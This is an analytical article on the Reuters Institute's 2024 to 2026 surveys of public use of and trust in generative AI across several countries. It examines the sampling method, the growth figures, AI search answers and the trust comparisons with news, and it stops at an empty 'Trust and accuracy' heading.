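# The Reuters Institute's 2025 survey on generative AI, news and society

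## What the survey is and how it was carried out

The *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, by Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025), reports the results of an opinion survey on generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or other media on request. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at the University of Oxford, published the report in October 2025. About 12,500 people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US answered questions about what they do with AI tools, what they expect the technology to do to society and how they feel about journalists using it. The main result is that the share of people using such a tool every week nearly doubled, from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, while only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI.

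Felix M. Simon is the Institute's research fellow in AI and news, and Richard Fletcher is its director of research. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen was the Institute's director when the series began in 2024. By 2025 he was a professor at the University of Copenhagen, whose Department of Communication commissioned the second survey with the Institute. The National Center for AI in Society in Denmark funded the 2025 report, and the Thomson Reuters Foundation provides core funding for AI and the Future of News, the project the report belongs to. YouGov did the polling for the survey, as it does for the Institute's annual *Digital News Report*, whose fifteenth edition drew on almost 100,000 respondents in 48 markets (Reuters Institute, 2026).

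### The 2024 survey

The 2025 survey repeats one that Fletcher and Nielsen (2024) carried out with seed funding from the news agency Reuters and reported in May 2024 in *What Does the Public in Six Countries Think of Generative AI in News?* They wanted to find out whether and how people use generative AI, and what people think of its use in journalism and in other areas of work and life. They also asked whether generative AI would become part of daily life for billions of people, like the internet, search engines and social media, or find few regular users, like blockchain and virtual reality. All of these earlier technologies had arrived with great fanfare.

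The six countries chosen for the survey are all fairly affluent, free and well connected but have very different media systems. The questionnaire covered awareness and use of AI tools, expectations of AI's impact, beliefs about what journalists already do with it, and opinions on what they ought to do with it. There have been three rounds, or waves, of the survey, in 2024, 2025 and 2026. In 2024, half the public had heard of ChatGPT and hardly anyone used it daily. Only repeating the survey could show how use would develop, so the later waves matter more than follow-ups usually do.

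### From panel to percentage

YouGov drew respondents from its opt-in online panels, which are made up of people who have signed up to answer surveys. In each country, it set quotas for age, gender, region and political leaning so that the sample would match the national population. Samples can still differ slightly from the population, so YouGov then weighted the answers using census figures or other accepted data on the same four traits. If people over 55 make up 40% of a country's adults but only 38% of its sample, each of their answers counts as about 1.05 answers (40/38). YouGov produced the weighted tables, while the Institute wrote the questions and interpreted the results.

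| Country | 2024 sample | 2024 fieldwork | 2025 sample | 2025 fieldwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 2,018 | 9–23 April | 2,010 | 6 June–4 July |
| Denmark | 2,011 | 9–22 April | 2,004 | 6 June–11 July |
| France | 2,056 | 9–22 April | 2,132 | 6 June–15 July |
| Japan | 2,007 | 16–30 April | 2,288 | 9 June–14 July |
| UK | 2,113 | 28 March–5 April | 2,041 | 5–23 June |
| US | 2,012 | 28 March–5 April | 2,090 | 6–19 June |
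| Total | 12,217 | 28 March–30 April | 12,565 | 5 June–15 July |

Most of the figures people quote from the survey are six-country averages, in which each country counts equally whatever its population. In 2025, the share who had heard of ChatGPT was 68% in Argentina, 70% in Japan, 73% in both the UK and the US, 77% in France and 79% in Denmark. The mean is 73.3%, reported as 73%. Denmark, with about six million people, counts as much towards that figure as the US, with well over 300 million. The average therefore describes a typical country among the six rather than a typical person living in them. A rise of 6 points in one country, with no change in the others, raises the average by 1 point.

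Notes under many of the 2025 charts list 12,217 respondents, although the national samples add up to 12,565. The smaller number is exactly the 2024 total, so the note was most likely copied from the earlier report. This probably did not affect the percentages, because the age groups that Simon and colleagues report for 2025 sum to 12,565.

The report describes growth "in just one year", but the midpoints of the two fieldwork periods are a little over 14 months apart. If change came at a steady pace, about a sixth of it happened in the extra two months or so. That is too little to overturn any large finding, but it makes annual growth look faster than it was.

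### What changed in the questionnaire

Respondents saw a list of 14 AI tools in 2024 and 13 in 2025. The 2025 list dropped Bing AI, Rakuten AI and the companion app Replika, added the Chinese systems DeepSeek and Manus AI, and replaced "YouChat", the chatbot of the search company You.com, with "You.com". The survey counts anyone who uses at least one listed tool as a user of AI, so changing the list can change the headline figure. The effect here is small, because in 2025 only 2% of respondents used DeepSeek weekly, and 1% each used You.com and Manus AI. The new entries could account for at most about 4 points of the 16-point rise in weekly use, and only if none of their users also used ChatGPT or another listed tool, which is very unlikely.

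Wording matters much more for individual brands. The 2024 list had "Meta AI (LLaMA)", and few people outside the field would know LLaMA, the language model behind the product. The 2025 entry mentioned WhatsApp and Instagram, the apps where people encounter Meta AI, and average recognition rose from 14% to 46%. Meta's rollout of the tool surely explains part of the rise, and the clearer label probably explains another part. In 2024, 16% of Americans and 15% of Argentinians said they had heard of YouChat. In 2025, 4% and 7% said they had heard of You.com. Some people probably said they recognised "YouChat" in 2024 only because the name sounds familiar. That is more likely than three quarters of the Americans who knew the product forgetting it during an AI boom.

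Other questions were new in 2025, so their results can't be compared with earlier ones. These covered AI-generated answers in search engines and whether people use AI for company or as an adviser. "Researching a topic" was also included as a possible use for the first time. The questions about sectors such as healthcare, government and news media changed too. In 2024, Fletcher and Nielsen asked how large an impact AI would have on each sector and whether people trusted the sector to use AI responsibly. In 2025, they asked how often each sector already uses AI and whether this would make dealing with that sector better or worse.

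### How large a change has to be

Simon and colleagues treat differences of 2 percentage points or less as meaningless and generally leave them out of the text. A textbook calculation gives a rough check on that rule. It assumes an ideal random sample, in which everyone in the country has the same chance of selection.

The standard error measures how far a survey result typically differs from the true share by chance alone. For a true share *p* and a sample of *n* people, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 1.12 points for a share near 50% and a sample of 2,000. A change between two waves includes the error of both, so its standard error is 1.12 × √2, or 1.58 points. If nothing had really changed, the measured difference would be within 1.96 times that figure, about 3.1 points, in 95 cases out of 100. In the six-country average, the chance errors of the separate samples partly cancel, so the 3.1-point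 threshold is divided by √6, giving about 1.3 points.

| Change between the 2024 and 2025 waves | Points needed, share near 50% | Points needed, share near 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, six-country average | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Everyone, one country | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Ages 18–24, six countries together | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Ages 18–24, one country (about 200 people) | 9.8 | 5.9 |

The authors' rule is stricter than necessary for the six-country average and too lenient for a single country when the share is anywhere near half. It is far too lenient for young adults in a single country, because a difference of 8 points could easily be noise. Weighting widens all of these thresholds somewhat, because some answers count for more than others. Rounding adds more uncertainty, since two published percentages that differ by 3 points may really differ by anything between 2 and 4.

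### Who answers, and how truthfully

Strictly speaking, this arithmetic doesn't apply to YouGov's samples, so the report gives no margin of error. The formula requires each person's chance of ending up in the sample, but people choose to join an opt-in panel, for reasons nobody fully observes. Quotas correct the mix only on the traits they cover. A sample can have the right number of women in their thirties from northern France and still be unrepresentative of them, if those who join panels spend more time online than those who don't. A larger sample would not fix this. The thresholds in the table are best read as minimums, since a change that falls short of them is weak evidence even under ideal conditions.

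The survey's figures probably overstate AI use in the whole population, according to the report. Online samples miss people who are offline, who tend to be older, poorer and less educated. Panels also attract too many people who are well educated and socially and politically active. Education was not among the quotas in 2024 or 2025, and educated people use AI somewhat more. Changes between the two years are more reliable than the levels in either year, because a bias that stays the same in both waves cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

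In a 2023 US study, the Pew Research Center compared opt-in samples and randomly recruited panels with benchmarks drawn mostly from government data. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 points on average and the random panels by 2.6, and the opt-in samples were especially inaccurate for adults under 30. Some of the error comes from people who click through a questionnaire without reading it and tend to answer yes. In another Pew test, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. These errors may not apply to YouGov's panels in six countries. But careless yes answers distort a result most when the true figure is close to zero, so the 1% who say they use Manus AI every week may mostly be careless respondents. The results for 18- to 24-year-olds also deserve more caution than the overall averages.

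Honest respondents can also misremember what they did last week, give the answer that sounds respectable, or understand a technical term differently from the researcher. Fletcher and Nielsen expected most respondents to think of free-standing products such as ChatGPT and overlook AI inside other services. This problem was modest in 2024 but has grown as companies have built AI into search engines, phones and messaging apps.

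### The 2026 wave

The Reuters Institute's third survey, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), adds Australia, Finland and Norway to the original six countries. The Norwegian organisation Fritt Ord initiated Norway's participation. According to Digi.no's *Nordmenn har stor betalingsvilje for KI-tjenester* (2026), 2,117 Norwegians answered between 14 August and 28 September 2026, and YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each of the nine countries. The media researcher Fabio Giglietto gives the same dates for the whole survey in a summary of the report. The survey again came a little over 14 months after the previous one, so the rises from 2024 to 2025 and from 2025 to 2026 cover almost equal periods.

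Trends come only from the six countries with past data. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) uses only those countries when describing growth but gives nine-country averages for many of the new findings, so readers need to check which average a figure uses. The three added countries, Australia, Finland and Norway, make up a third of the nine. If AI use there were on average 9 points higher than in the original six, switching from the six-country average to the nine-country one would raise the figure by 3 points without anyone having changed their habits.

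The researchers also expanded the questionnaire. They measured knowledge of AI with 52 true-or-false statements, showing each respondent only some of them to keep the survey short. They also asked about AI that people come across in services they use for other purposes. Giglietto's summary of Simon and colleagues lists education among the 2026 quotas, alongside the four traits from the earlier waves. Adding education should improve the samples, but it also makes the third wave slightly less comparable with the first two. If it brought in more people with little formal education, who use AI less, the survey would understate growth in AI use between 2025 and 2026.

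## Use of AI tools, and what people used them for

Across the six countries, 61% of people in 2025 had used a standalone AI tool at least once, up from 40% in 2024, and 34% used one weekly or more often, up from 18%. Both measures come from one question, which asked how often respondents typically use each listed tool for any purpose.

Regular use grew faster than experimentation. About 45% of those who had ever tried a tool were weekly users in 2024, and 56% were in 2025. Daily use across the six countries rose from 7% to 16%, and then to 28% in 2026, according to Giglietto's summary of the Reuters Institute's 2026 report. Still, two thirds of people were not weekly users in 2025, and many had tried a tool but not kept using it. In the UK, 19% had used ChatGPT only once or twice, slightly more than used it every week.

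### Where the growth came from

| Country | Weekly use 2024 | Weekly use 2025 | Rise in points | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 21% | 51% | 30 | 2.4 |
| Denmark | 15% | 34% | 19 | 2.3 |
| Japan | 11% | 26% | 15 | 2.4 |
| UK | 13% | 28% | 15 | 2.2 |
| France | 16% | 27% | 11 | 1.7 |
| US | 31% | 36% | 5 | 1.2 |
| Six-country average | 17.8% | 33.7% | 15.8 | 1.9 |

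Argentina accounts for 30 of the 95 percentage points that the countries gained in total. Without it, the average would have risen by 13 points rather than 16, from 17.2% to 30.2%, which is still a very large rise for 14 months.

Meta AI probably explains much of Argentina's lead. Simon and colleagues note that 75% of Argentinians use WhatsApp, one of the apps where Meta offers the tool. In 2025, 24% of Argentinians used Meta AI weekly, compared with an average of around 6% in the other five countries. While 31% of Argentinians used ChatGPT weekly, another 20% used only other tools on the list. Some of that 20% may also have used Meta AI in 2024 without recognising it under its old label, "Meta AI (LLaMA)". If so, part of the 30-point rise reflects a change in reporting rather than in use.

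In the US, by contrast, use started 10 points higher than in any other country but rose by only 5 points, slightly more than chance would easily produce in one country. This may be partly because most Americans who were keen on AI had already started using it by 2024. If that were the only reason, growth should have stayed slow, but Simon reports that weekly use in the US rose 13 points to 49% in 2026.

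The 2024 figure for the US may have been too high. If it had been about 24%, weekly use in the US would have risen 12 points in 2025 and 13 in 2026, much like in the other countries. The 2024 survey listed 14 tools, which gave a careless respondent 14 chances to be counted as a weekly user, and an unusually large number of Americans that year said they had heard of the obscure YouChat. This explanation is a guess, and the 2025 list was almost as long, with 13 tools. But the 2026 result makes it hard to read the small rise in 2025 as a sign that American demand was running out.

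### Which tools, and at what age

ChatGPT was the most used tool in all six countries. Its weekly use across them doubled from 11% to 22%, while Google's Gemini rose from 4% to 11%, Meta AI from 3% to 9% and Microsoft's Copilot from 4% to 6%. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, rose from 0.5% to 2%. Anthropic's Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity stayed at 1%, despite the attention they get in the technology press.

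The core user bases of ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI doubled, but Copilot's did not, although Simon and colleagues write that every major tool's did. Even assuming the most growth that rounding allows, Copilot rose from 3.5% to just under 6.5%, which is less than double. Snapchat's My AI did not grow. According to Giglietto's summary of the Reuters Institute findings, ChatGPT had reached 34% by 2026, and weekly users used an average of about two tools.

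Age makes more difference to AI use than anything else the report examines, including education. Across the six countries, 59% of people aged 18–24 used an AI tool weekly in 2025, compared with 20% of those aged 55 and over. But the older group was more than four times as large in the sample, so it included more weekly users, roughly 1,070 compared with about 720 in the youngest group.

Most of the age gap comes from ChatGPT, which 47% of the youngest group and 9% of the oldest used weekly. For Gemini, the figures were 16% and 7%. Copilot and Meta AI showed hardly any gap, with weekly use between 5% and 9% in both groups. The report attributes this to their being built into products that people of all ages already use, such as WhatsApp, which includes Meta AI. To use ChatGPT, people have to hear about it, decide to try it, and go to a website or install an app, and younger people tend to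 take those steps sooner.

Copilot and Meta AI may plausibly have smaller age gaps because they are built into products that nearly everyone uses, but so is Gemini, which does have an age gap. Young people may also ignore Copilot and Meta AI because they already use ChatGPT. That would narrow the gap for those two tools even if age affected people's willingness to use every AI tool equally. The survey can't separate the two explanations.

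The report also lists Grok among the tools with minimal age differences. The gap is only four percentage points, with 5% of the youngest group using it and 1% of the oldest, because so few people use Grok. But the youngest group was five times as likely to use it as the oldest, about the same ratio as for ChatGPT.

### From making things to finding things out

The survey separately asked what people had tried to use AI for in the last week, "even if it didn't work". In 2024, the most common answer was creating media (14%), which includes text and computer code as well as images, audio and video, followed by getting information (11%). In 2025, getting information was more common, at 24%, compared with 21% for creating media. These figures and those in the table below are six-country averages. Simon describes the 38% for 2026 as an average "across countries", but he presents it as part of a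 trend with the earlier figures, so it almost certainly covers the same six.

| Used AI for this in the last week | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| Researching a topic | not asked | 15% | 24% |
| Asking advice | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Answering factual questions | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| Getting news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

More people also used AI for other information tasks in 2025 than in 2024. Generating ideas rose from 6% to 9%, getting recommendations from 4% to 8%, summarising text from 5% to 8% and translation from 4% to 7%. In media creation, only making images grew much, from 5% to 9%. Simon and colleagues connect this increase with companies giving more people free access to image generators. Writing an email or letter rose from 6% to 7%, while creative writing stayed at 5% and making video at 3%.

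Use of AI for programming stayed at 4% although the coding tools improved a great deal that year. The authors suggest that those who wanted to code with AI were already doing so in 2024. Also, most people never write a program, so better tools could attract few new users.

If everyone who reported a purpose was also a weekly user, the share of weekly users who made media with AI fell from about 78% in 2024 to 62% in 2025. The share who used it to get information rose from 61% to 71%, and then to 75% in 2026. More people made media with AI in 2025 mainly because more people used AI at all, while information-seeking also grew because a larger share of users did it.

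The authors warn that the line between the two purposes is fuzzy, since every answer from a generative AI system is newly created media. For example, "creating summaries" is on the media list, where 7% chose it, and "summarising text" is on the information list, where 8% did. Someone who pasted in a long report and asked for the main points could reasonably tick either one. The shares of people reporting each purpose also add up to 45% in 2025, when only 34% were weekly users, so on the same assumption as before, at least 11% of the public must have done both in the same week.

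The order of the two purposes in 2025 doesn't mean much, because a 3-point lead could depend on how people classify their summaries. The doubling of information use is a much more reliable finding. It is far too large for that kind of confusion to explain, and the increase continued in 2026.

The 2025 survey also covered, for the first time, the use of AI for social interaction, for example as a friend or adviser. Across the six countries, 7% had used it this way in the last week. The figure was 13% among those aged 18–24 and 4% among those aged 55 and over. This category also overlaps with others, so a person who asked ChatGPT how to handle a quarrel with a sister might report social interaction, asking advice or both.

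### News

Simon and colleagues report that weekly use of AI for news doubled, from 3% to 6%. "Doubled" is probably a little generous.

| Country | Used AI for news in the last week, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 4% | 11% |
| US | 8% | 9% |
| Japan | 3% | 6% |
| Denmark | 1% | 3% |
| France | 2% | 2% |
| UK | 2% | 2% |

The means of these rounded figures are 3.3% and 5.5%, an increase of about two thirds. In the 2025 sample, 731 people, or 5.8% of all respondents, had used AI for news, so the true figure was probably slightly above 5.5%. Because of the rounding, it is just possible that use doubled. Argentina and Japan account for 10 of the 13 percentage points gained across the countries, and the report describes the other countries as static.

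News is a small part of what people do with AI. In 2025, only a quarter of those who used it for information used it to get news. Use for news varied little by age, from 8% of people aged 18–24 to 5% of those aged 55 and over. But the younger group was three times as likely to use AI at all, so among weekly users, older people were more likely to use it for news (about one in four, compared with one in seven of the younger users).

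The survey asked the 731 news users what they had used AI tools for. The most common answer was asking for the latest news (54%), followed by asking a follow-up question about a story (47%), having a story summarised (40%), finding or evaluating a source (37%) and making a story easier to understand (35%). More than half of these people lived in Argentina or the US, so the results largely reflect how people in those two countries use AI for news.

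The authors conclude from these answers that older people mostly use AI to get the latest news, while younger people use it to help them navigate the news. Their main example is that 48% of the news users aged 18–24 had asked AI to make a story easier to understand, compared with 27% of those aged 55 and over. The younger group had only 86 people, about 41 of whom had done this, and the older group had 244. The real gap could be anywhere from about 9 to 33 percentage points, by the standard formula for random samples.

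Careless answers could distort the results more in such a small group than in the whole sample. If 2% of all young respondents ticked boxes without reading and ended up among the news users, they would make up a quarter of that group. The pattern across ages is also less clear than comparing the youngest and oldest groups suggests, because the three groups in between all lie between 34% and 38%. The other half of the conclusion has better support, because the share asking for the latest news rises from 39% in the youngest group to 50%, 53% and 60% in the next three, and is 59% in the oldest.

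In the same six countries, use of AI for news reached 9% in 2026. The Institute's *Digital News Report*, a separate survey, found a similar rise across 48 markets, from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, with 16% of under-35s and 7% of older people getting news from chatbots, according to Press Gazette. But the report found no increase in the US, the UK or France, and the UK had the lowest figure of any market, at 4%.

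These two results are hard to reconcile. If news use in the US, the UK and France had stayed at its 2025 level, the combined figures for Argentina, Denmark and Japan would have had to slightly more than double to bring the six-country average up to 9%. Differences in the questions may explain some of the mismatch. Timing probably explains some too, because the Institute published the *Digital News Report* in June 2026, and fieldwork for the third AI survey didn't begin until August.

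So far, people who get news from AI seem to be those who already follow the news closely. In the *Digital News Report*, 38% of chatbot news users were "news lovers", compared with 22% of all respondents, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Tellef S. Raabe of Fritt Ord, who helped design the 2026 AI survey, said in a press release quoted by Digi.no that the heaviest news users in Norway are also the most likely to use AI for news. If this pattern holds more widely, chatbots had by 2026 mostly given keen readers another source and had not brought in many people who ignore the news.

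### Did AI spread three times as fast as the internet?

In the 2025 report, Simon and colleagues write that AI use in these countries had grown "in just one year" by the same proportion as internet use did over about three years in the late 1990s and early 2000s. They conclude that AI was spreading roughly three times as fast in relative terms.

The surveys were a little over 14 months apart, though, and three years is about two and a half times that. Since "about three years" is itself a rough figure, the difference between two and a half and three matters little.

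A larger problem is that the AI figure counts people who use a tool every week, while internet statistics of the kind cited in the report usually count anyone who has been online in the past three months, which includes many more occasional users. A looser measure gives a higher starting point, which makes proportional growth smaller. In the survey, the share of people who had ever used AI, the loosest measure, grew by a factor of 1.5, while weekly use grew by a factor of 1.9.

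*Sju av ti nordmenn bruker kunstig intelligens* (2026), a report by Norway's public broadcaster NRK, cites official statistics showing that the share of Norwegians aged 16–79 who had used generative AI in the past three months rose from 54% in 2025 to 69% in 2026. That 15-point rise is close to the pace in the six countries, but it is an increase of only 28% on the starting figure. Norway isn't typical, because it was ahead of the rest of Europe in 2025. However, the looser three-month measure would also show AI reaching any given share of the public sooner after its launch.

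AI has spread faster than the internet did, but much of the difference reflects how little it costs to start using AI. In the 1990s, most people who wanted to go online at home had to buy a computer and a modem and pay for a connection. ChatGPT has a free version that runs on phones and computers people already own, over the internet connection they already pay for. Its faster spread doesn't show that people wanted AI more than they had wanted the internet, or that AI changed their lives more quickly.

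Weekly use in the six countries then rose from 34% to 51% in 2026, with no sign in these figures of levelling off. The gain was 17 points, compared with 16 in the previous interval, which was nearly the same length. Relative growth slowed from a factor of 1.9 to 1.5, and use would have had to reach 64% to match the earlier rate. But fewer people were left to take up the tools. The first rise equalled about 20% of those who were not weekly users at the start of the interval, and the second about 26%.

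Simon now makes a different comparison, saying that AI has spread faster than smartphones or the internet did, at least in the US. He presumably counts from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, less than four years before the 2026 survey. This claim is more reliable than the earlier one because it doesn't depend on a single interval between surveys, although the point about cost applies even more to smartphones, which people had to buy.

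In 2026, an average of 18% of people across all nine countries had paid access to an AI tool, either privately or through work or school, and Norway had the highest share at 26%, Digi.no reports. Most people had not recently used an AI agent, which carries out a series of steps on a user's behalf. Across the same countries, 14% had used one for a real task in the week before the survey, 13% had tried one as an experiment, and 67% had not used one at all. There are no earlier figures for paid access or agent use.

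## AI-generated search answers and trust in AI

Unlike ChatGPT, which people have to choose to open, AI-generated search answers appear whether or not anyone asks for them. The best known are Google's AI Overviews, short texts that its Gemini model generates above the usual links. In 2025, Simon and colleagues asked for the first time whether people had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week. Across the six countries, 54% said they had, compared with 34% who used a standalone AI tool weekly.

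| Country | Saw an AI answer in the last week | Did not | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 70% | 16% | 14% |
| UK | 64% | 16% | 19% |
| US | 61% | 21% | 18% |
| Denmark | 54% | 23% | 23% |
| Japan | 46% | 44% | 10% |
| France | 29% | 40% | 31% |
| Six-country average | 54% | 27% | 19% |

Age made less difference to whether people had seen AI search answers than to whether they used standalone tools. Going by how many respondents in each age group got the follow-up questions, about 73% of those aged 18–24 had seen an AI answer, compared with 42% of those aged 55 and over. Weekly use of a standalone tool was three times as common in the younger group.

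### Whether people recognise an AI answer

The French result is a useful check on these figures. In France, 29% of respondents said they had seen an AI answer, although Google handled 89% of searches there and, to the authors' knowledge, had not launched AI Overviews in the country at the time of the survey. Journal du Net's *Google lance AI Overviews en France sans concertation* (2026) reported that Google launched the feature there on 22 July 2026, a year after the fieldwork ended.

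Some of the 29% were surely right, since Microsoft's Bing had 5% of French searches and people who mostly use Google at home may use Bing at work. Others may have counted ChatGPT as a search engine, or mistaken an older Google feature, the box of text copied from a web page, for AI. A figure as high as 29% probably includes a good number of people who were mistaken.

If a quarter of people who saw no AI answer said they had seen one, the true figure would be about 5% in France, and the average for the other five countries would fall from 59% to about 45%. The 45% is still above the 35% who used a standalone AI tool weekly in those five countries. So even under this harsh assumption, the report's claim that more people come across AI in search than use a chatbot holds, at least outside France. The true figures would be higher if some people saw an AI answer without noticing it.

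Browsing records provide a second check on the US figure. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025, 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. The Reuters Institute's US figure was higher, at 61% for a single week in June, even though a week should give a lower number than a month. But Pew covered only Google searches and only some of people's devices, and Google may have been showing more summaries by June, so the Reuters Institute's figure looks only a little high.

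### Clicking through to sources

The Reuters Institute also asked people who had seen AI answers how often they click through to the sources. Of these, 33% said always or often, 37% sometimes and 28% rarely or never. Among those aged 18–24, 39% said always or often, compared with 28% of those aged 55 and over.

Simon and colleagues warn that people may not do what they say, but call their results "broadly in line" with web-tracking data, citing the Pew study. That study gives little reason to think so, since it found that users clicked a link inside the AI summary in just 1% of visits to pages that had one.

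Pew counted visits and the survey counted people, so a low share of visits with a click is compatible with many people clicking now and then. Pew's sample made 12,593 searches that produced a summary, or about 24 for each person who saw any. Someone who followed a link in one of those 24 would have clicked in only 4% of visits, but could still truthfully answer "sometimes".

Pew's finding is much harder to reconcile with a third of people saying they click always or often. If that third made all the clicks Pew recorded, and saw as many summaries as everyone else, they followed a link in only about 3% of the summaries they saw, which is too rare to call "often". Respondents may also have counted clicks on the ordinary results below the summary, which Pew observed in another 8% of visits. In that case, the same third could have clicked up to 27% of the time, which some people might call "often".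 Either respondents overstated how often they click, or many of them interpreted the question differently than the researchers intended.

Pew's method has gaps too. The researchers re-ran each search in April to see whether it produced a summary, so they will have misclassified some pages. They also matched clicks against only the first three sources in each summary. These problems could change the 1% figure somewhat, but not plausibly by enough to fit the survey.

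Pew's better-known finding is that people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when a summary appeared and 15% when none did. They also ended their browsing session more often after a page with a summary (26% of visits, compared with 16%). Part of the difference in clicking probably comes from the summaries and part from the kind of search, but the study doesn't show how much each contributes. Only 8% of one- or two-word searches produced a summary, compared with 53% of those with ten words or more. Many very short searches are a way of getting to a known website, so they usually end in a click, while questions about simple facts may have led to few clicks even without a summary.

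Chatbots seem to send even fewer people to original sources. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, an article on the Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, puts the share who regularly click through at 4%. That is far below the 33% for AI search answers, though the two figures come from different surveys and cover different products.

### Publishers' search traffic

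News publishers care about clicks because search visitors bring in advertising money and subscribers. In October 2025, Simon and colleagues thought the feared collapse in search traffic had not yet reached the industry as a whole. They relied on figures from Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic to news sites, and noted that many news searches don't trigger an AI answer.

That judgement soon looked outdated. In its January 2026 forecast for the news industry, the Reuters Institute reported that search traffic to publishers had fallen by about a third during 2025. Publishers expected a further drop of 43% over three years, a figure that Journal du Net quoted when AI Overviews reached France. The fall of a third is stronger evidence because it was measured, whereas the 43% is a forecast by executives in dispute with Google over AI Overviews and reflects their mood more than future traffic.

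A fall in publishers' traffic could be due to AI summaries, the most obvious explanation, but also to changes in how Google ranks pages or to people searching less. In the 2026 survey, people who use AI for information said they use both news sites and search engines less than before, with a larger drop for search engines, according to Simon. A publisher's traffic statistics would look much the same whether a reader stopped at a summary on Google or asked a chatbot instead of searching.

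Marc Feuillée, head of the Figaro group and of an alliance of French news publishers, called the launch a turning point. Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026) reported that French daily newspapers filed a complaint with the competition authority within three weeks, before data on the launch's effects were available. The late launch creates a decent natural experiment. Comparing search traffic to French news sites before and after July 2026 with traffic over the same period in countries that already had the feature would isolate its effect far better than a worldwide trend can.

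### Trust in search answers

Half of those who had seen AI search answers in 2025 said they trusted them, and 20% said they distrusted them. Most of the rest neither trusted nor distrusted them. Trust was slightly higher among those aged 18–24 (54%) than among those aged 55 and over (46%). The UK was the most sceptical country, with 40% trusting the answers and 32% distrusting them. In Japan and Argentina, more than half trusted the answers and no more than 12% distrusted them.

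Simon and colleagues also invited people to explain their views in their own words. The dominant theme was speed and convenience. Many also believed that AI "knows" more because it draws on so much material. One respondent said an answer was usually "close to what I'm looking for". The authors connect this with satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for something good enough instead of searching for the best.

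Others said they check AI answers against other sources, especially on health or politics, and the authors conclude that trust is conditional. This is plausible, but the evidence is a handful of quotations, with no count of how many people said the same. People may also say they check more often than they do. Pew's browsing data suggest that they rarely click the links in AI summaries, although they could check by running another search.

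Of those who trusted AI-generated search answers, 46% said they always or often click through to the sources, compared with 20% of those who distrusted the answers. The report suggests that people may use the links to read further rather than to check the answer, or that those who click may come to trust the answers because they find that the sources match.

The published figures, including the overall share of 33%, imply that about 20% of people who neither trusted nor distrusted the answers always or often clicked through to the sources, the same share as among those who distrusted them. If people mainly used the links to check the answers, those who distrusted them should click more than those who were neutral, but they don't. People who distrust the AI answer may skip it and scroll down to the ordinary results, which wouldn't count as clicking through to its sources.

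Another explanation is that some respondents favour the positive end of every scale, so they report both more trust and more clicking. This could account for a fair part of the 26-point difference, given how much reported clicking differs from the clicking Pew observed.

### Trust in named tools and the trust gap

The survey asked all respondents how much they trust each of the 13 standalone tools. ChatGPT had the highest share who trust it, at 29%, followed by Gemini at 18%, and Copilot and Meta AI at 12% each. These shares include people who had never heard of the tool, so they partly reflect how well known each tool is. Dividing each figure by the share who had heard of the tool changes the comparison.

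| Tool | Trusted by, of everyone | Had heard of it | Trusted by, of those who had heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29% | 73% | 40% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 12% | 32% | 38% |
| Google Gemini | 18% | 50% | 36% |
| Meta AI | 12% | 46% | 26% |

ChatGPT's large lead in trust mostly reflects how well known it is. Among people who know the products, it is roughly level with Copilot and Gemini, and rounding could account for much of the difference. Meta AI is less trusted even among people who know it. It was also one of the few tools with a clearly negative net score, at −4, compared with +12 for ChatGPT. The authors note that low awareness reduces the figures for lesser-known brands.

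The authors are less careful when they compare ChatGPT with the news. In every country except Argentina, more people trusted the news in their country than trusted ChatGPT, which the authors call a significant "trust gap". But 27% of respondents had not heard of ChatGPT, whereas everyone has heard of the news. The final column of the next table shows trust in ChatGPT among only those who had heard of it.

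| Country | Trust news | Trust ChatGPT, of everyone | Trust ChatGPT, of those who had heard of it | Gap, everyone | Gap, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 72% | 32% | 41% | 40 | 31 |
| Japan | 60% | 31% | 44% | 29 | 16 |
| UK | 45% | 20% | 27% | 25 | 18 |
| US | 36% | 27% | 37% | 9 | −1 |
| France | 36% | 27% | 35% | 9 | 1 |
| Argentina | 31% | 37% | 54% | −6 | −23 |

The gap between trust in news and trust in ChatGPT remains large in Denmark, Japan and the UK. It nearly disappears in the US and France, and in Argentina ChatGPT's lead over the news grows from 6 points to 23. Much of the variation comes from differences in how much people trust the news. Danes trust ChatGPT more than Americans do, but the Danish gap is so wide because 72% of Danes trust their news.

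The adjustment is rough. It compares news trust among everyone with ChatGPT trust among people who have heard of ChatGPT, who are probably younger and better educated and may trust the news more or less than average. The Institute could test the comparison properly with its own data by taking both figures from the same people. People who haven't heard of ChatGPT also might not trust it at the same rate if they had. The original 29% is the better figure for how many people in a country trust ChatGPT, while 40% is better for how many of those who know it trust it.

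The later *Digital News Report 2026* shows the same effect. About a fifth of people trusted chatbot answers and 37% trusted the news, according to Tobitt (2026) in *Publishing trends for 2026*. Among people who use chatbots, 44% trusted the answers, The Decoder reports.

The base also matters when comparing search answers with chatbots. The net score was +30 for search answers and +12 for ChatGPT, but only the 54% who had seen such answers were asked whether they trusted them. Of the whole public, 27% trusted them and 11% distrusted them, for a net score of about +16, which is close to ChatGPT's. This calculation probably makes search answers look slightly better than they should, because it treats everyone who hadn't knowingly seen one as having no opinion, whereas people who had heard of ChatGPT but never used it could say they distrusted it.

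### Trust and accuracy

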